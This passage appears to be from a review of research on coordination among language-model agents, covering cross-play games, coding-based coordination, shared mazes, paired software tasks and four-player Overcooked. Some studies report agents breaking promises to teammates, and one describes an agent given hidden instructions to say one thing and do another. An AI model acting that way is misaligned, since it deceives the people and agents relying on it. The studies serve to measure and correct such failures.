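The instruction worked very well in Cat and Dog, where four models, tested in every pairing, scored 5 points each time. Without it, the pairings averaged 3.3 points. When the prompt instead contained examples of good play from three other games, they averaged 4.3, though each pairing played only five games. Across the nine games with copies, the instruction reduced Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate in six and GPT-5.2's in five.

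However, agents also avoid conventions that would have helped. In the ten-round game, Grok's average fell from 95.8 to 50.0 and GPT-5.2's from 82.7 to 50.0, because both now took the safe option every round and never established a code. On the bridge, Grok's failure rate rose from 14% to 30% because each player waited for the other to cross. Its average score still improved, from −150 to −16, because a long wait loses far fewer points than a collapse, which loses 1,000.

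The instruction had a similar effect on programs written in advance. It raised the average score between different models in Cat and Dog from −0.5 to 4.5, but lowered it in the symmetrical Tiny Hanabi from 9.5 to 7.1, because some programs stopped using the alphabetical code that had been working.

Hayler and colleagues consider excessive caution better than relying on brittle conventions, but that depends on the teammate. In the ten-round game, a safe score of 50 points is much less than GPT-5.2 earned with a copy of itself, but twice what programs from different models earned together.

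An automated search for a better instruction produced one sentence telling agents to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a teammate might have. Grok did better with it than with the hand-written version, and programs from different models improved modestly. Neither instruction helped in a small version of Hanabi with three colours and three numbers. In a common failure, one player treated every hinted card as safe to play when the player giving the hint did not mean that.

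### Programs that a model can test and revise

Newer models do much better when they can try out their programs. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave each model two hours to write a program, run it with copies of itself and revise it. The aim was still for the program to work well with independently written ones. Each two-hour run started from scratch with a differently worded prompt.

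The table gives average scores in OvercookedV2 when agents from separate runs of the same method play together. "Best earlier method" is the highest of the four cross-play scores that Gessler and colleagues reported for each layout.

| Layout | Best earlier method | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Demo Cook, simple | 112 | 174 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 62 | 162 | 211 | 203 |
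| Grounded Coordination, simple | 46 | 129 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 6 | 133 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | 6 | 155 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | 23 | 202 | 177 | 218 |

The programs also worked with programs from other models. In every layout, pairs of different models scored higher than the best earlier method did when its own runs were paired with each other. Memorized solutions probably explain little of this, because GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six layouts and the models also did well in two new ones that the researchers designed.

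GPT-5.6 Sol almost always relied on an ambiguous signal in Cat and Dog, yet it far outscored the earlier methods here, so a better model can't be the whole explanation for the two studies' different results. Unlike in Cat and Dog, it could test its program here, and Chirra and colleagues found that repeated revision was essential for consistently good cross-play. A kitchen game also gives players time to recover. In the Test-Time Protocol layouts, they can change a code that fails, whereas Cat and Dog ends after one guess.

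The stated goal also matters. When Chirra and colleagues asked models for the highest score with a copy, the stronger models wrote more specialized programs and had a larger gap between their self-play and cross-play scores.

In Hanabi, the programs still trail the best trained agents. GPT-6 Astra's and Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged about 19.5 between runs, compared with 24.4 for agents trained with a large entropy bonus. But language models can follow written conventions. Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 14.9 with a bot that follows conventions popular among human players, and 20.3 when the prompt described those conventions. None of the trained agents averaged more than 5.6 with the bot, however well they played with each other. When people already share a convention, learning it is much more useful than avoiding conventions.

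### How far the claim of robustness holds

These studies narrow Agashe and colleagues' claim that language-model agents are robust to unseen teammates. Agashe and colleagues tested their agents mostly in Overcooked, where the state of the kitchen often makes clear what a teammate is doing. In their Hanabi tests, the unfamiliar teammates had been trained to give hints that need no private code. Neither game tested much how agents handle a signal with two equally reasonable meanings. Models that had never practised the task often failed on such signals in the same way as self-play agents.

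Hayler and colleagues also argue in an earlier abstract that specialized scaffolds tend to overfit narrow tasks such as Overcooked. The success of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 with ordinary coding tools makes this less of a concern for new models. However, a model that spends two hours testing a program with copies of itself has prepared for the task, even though its parameters don't change. The evidence for robustness is therefore strongest when an agent can test its policy beforehand or correct a misunderstanding during play, and weakest when it has only one chance to interpret an ambiguous signal.

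### Identical agents that make the same choice

Two copies of a model may agree on everything and still fail, because some tasks require them to act differently. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied this with teams whose agents act simultaneously and can't exchange messages. In one scenario, two agents have ten steps to collect eight balls. Some balls must be chosen by exactly one agent, and others by both agents in the same step.

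If both agents choose ball $k$ with probability $p_k$, their chances of choosing the same ball and different balls are

$$P_{\text{same}} = \sum_k p_k^2, \qquad P_{\text{different}} = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

Two agents that always pick the same favourite ball never divide the work. If each picks at random from eight balls, they choose different ones 87.5% of the time and the same one 12.5% of the time. Any randomness that makes them more likely to choose different balls reduces their chance of choosing the same ball by the same amount.

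Without randomness, the agents failed every episode in which they had to divide the balls. Labelling one agent Leader and the other Follower did not help, because the labels did not specify which balls belonged to whom. After each collision, both agents changed their plans in the same way and collided again.

Asking each agent to predict its teammate helped the agents divide the work, but not reliably. Two agents that predict each other in the same way can still make the same choice, as Mu and colleagues' pairs of order-1 agents did. Predictions were more than 90% accurate when the agents had to meet, which they managed even without predicting, but only about 30% accurate when they had to separate.

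Yuan and colleagues' remedy, also called Theory of Scene, replaces teammate prediction with a plan for the whole team. The model first decides whether the roles already divide the work, then whether each target needs all the agents at once, only one, or several stages in order. It uses this to divide the work and takes the part that goes with its role. The Leader might take the first half of a list of balls and the Follower the rest. Success across the researchers' scenarios rose from 71.1% with teammate prediction to 99.6%. In Overcooked, a normalized measure of output rose from 1.41 to 1.67.

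The method works because copies tend to derive the same division from the same scene. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that agents with different styles of reasoning may derive different divisions. If one agent lists the balls by colour and the other by distance, the first half of one list can overlap with the second half of the other. Agents from different developers would therefore need a shared way to order the work, as well as agreed roles.

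### Solving a maze by conversation

Agents that can talk could settle these questions before they act. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on mazes that two agents solve through free conversation. Each agent sees a copy of a six-by-six maze with about half the squares hidden, and the two copies together show the whole maze. The agents have to agree on each move and have up to 50 turns.

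To separate cooperation from maze-solving, the researchers also tested each model alone, first with the whole maze and then with both incomplete copies of it. About a third of the models did significantly worse when they had to combine the two copies themselves. Nearly all did even worse when they had to share the same information with another instance of the same model. The drop was especially large for some small models trained to imitate larger ones.

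In one conversation, two copies of Grok 3 misunderstood each other because they ordered coordinates differently. The first agent gave each square's row and then its column, without stating the order, and the second gave column and then row. Neither noticed the difference, because the start (1, 1) and the goal (5, 5) are the same in either order. They ruled out an open square and agreed to move onto a wall. The first agent had also wrongly reported the wall as open.

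When models of different strengths worked together, the result depended heavily on which one spoke first. Davidson and colleagues then had a stronger model handle the opening turns before a weaker one took over, which closed much of the gap. The models tested included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now several generations old, so the size of the gap may have changed.

### Writing software in pairs

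Software developers face a similar problem when they change the same program at the same time. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks in which two agents each add a feature to the same codebase. The features are compatible but often involve overlapping code. The agents work on separate copies and can send each other messages, but cannot see each other's edits. They succeed only if their changes merge and the result passes the tests for both features.

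In the January 2026 version, pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that wrote both features. In the later conference version, Khatua and colleagues report that human pairs solved nine in ten tasks under the same restrictions, while agents solved three in ten, so the restrictions alone don't explain the agents' low success rate. Weak programming doesn't fully explain it either, because the best models failed about half the time even when each agent could write its own feature alone.

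The agents used up to 20% of their steps on messages. The messages reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. One pair agreed on exactly which lines each agent would edit but never discussed which parameter values their code should use, and their changes merged but failed.

Pairs that began with a plan had conflicts in 29.4% of tasks, compared with 51.5% for pairs that did not. This fits Davidson and colleagues' finding that the start of a conversation matters, though better pairs may have been more likely to plan.

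Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failures to identify the main causes:

- In 42%, one agent had explained its plan, but the other carried on as if that work would not happen.
- In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised.
- In 26%, the agents did not exchange necessary information, for example because one ignored a direct question.

In the most common case, the agent had been told what its teammate would do, so better prediction would not have helped. The agent lacked functional theory of mind. The agents could not easily rely on each other's promises because neither could check the other's copy of the code. The researchers suggest that agents should include evidence in their messages, such as the edited code itself.

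On a sample of 46 tasks, success fell as teams grew, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

### Detecting and correcting a faulty teammate

A teammate that breaks its promises is harder to deal with if it still sounds cooperative. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) tests such a teammate in a four-player version of Overcooked. Every player ran on GPT-5.4 mini and could send messages during play. In most episodes, one player had hidden instructions to misbehave about 30% of the time. It might say one thing and do another, take over its teammates' jobs, or leave ingredients in inconvenient places.

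The other players could not change the faulty player's behaviour, so the team could recover only by reorganizing around it. Heo and colleagues ran 720 episodes across three kitchens. They also tested a stronger instruction for the other players to identify who was causing a problem and tell that player what to do. For each instruction, the table shows how often the team blamed the faulty player, how often it also described the problem in the same message, and how many soups it made.

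| Faulty behaviour | Blamed | Blamed with a description | Soups, ordinary instruction | Soups, stronger instruction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | – | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Says one thing, does another | 90% | 61% | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Takes over others' jobs | 88% | 54% | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Misplaces ingredients | 97% | 31% | 2.7 | 4.8 |

Teams nearly always blamed the faulty player eventually, but this alone did not help them recover. They recovered most clearly when the player's actions contradicted its words, which was also the fault they described most often. A teammate could compare what this player had promised with the state of the kitchen and see at once what still needed doing. In nearly half of the correcting messages about this player, the speaker changed its own plans to do the unfinished work.

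A misplaced ingredient causes a delay several steps later, elsewhere in the kitchen. Teams often repeated the same order to the faulty player without working out where the ingredient had gone. Heo and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on identifying both who is at fault and what went wrong. This is plausible, but they compared different kinds of fault, and misplaced ingredients may be harder to work around even with a correct diagnosis.

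The stronger instruction helped with the two more damaging faults, but healthy teams made three fewer soups per episode. Players treated ordinary delays as somebody's fault, and both the accuser and the accused had to stop work to deal with the accusation. Teams with a player that misplaces ingredients made 2.1 more soups under the same instruction. If that were the only possible fault, the instruction would raise average output only if at least 59% of teams had such a player.
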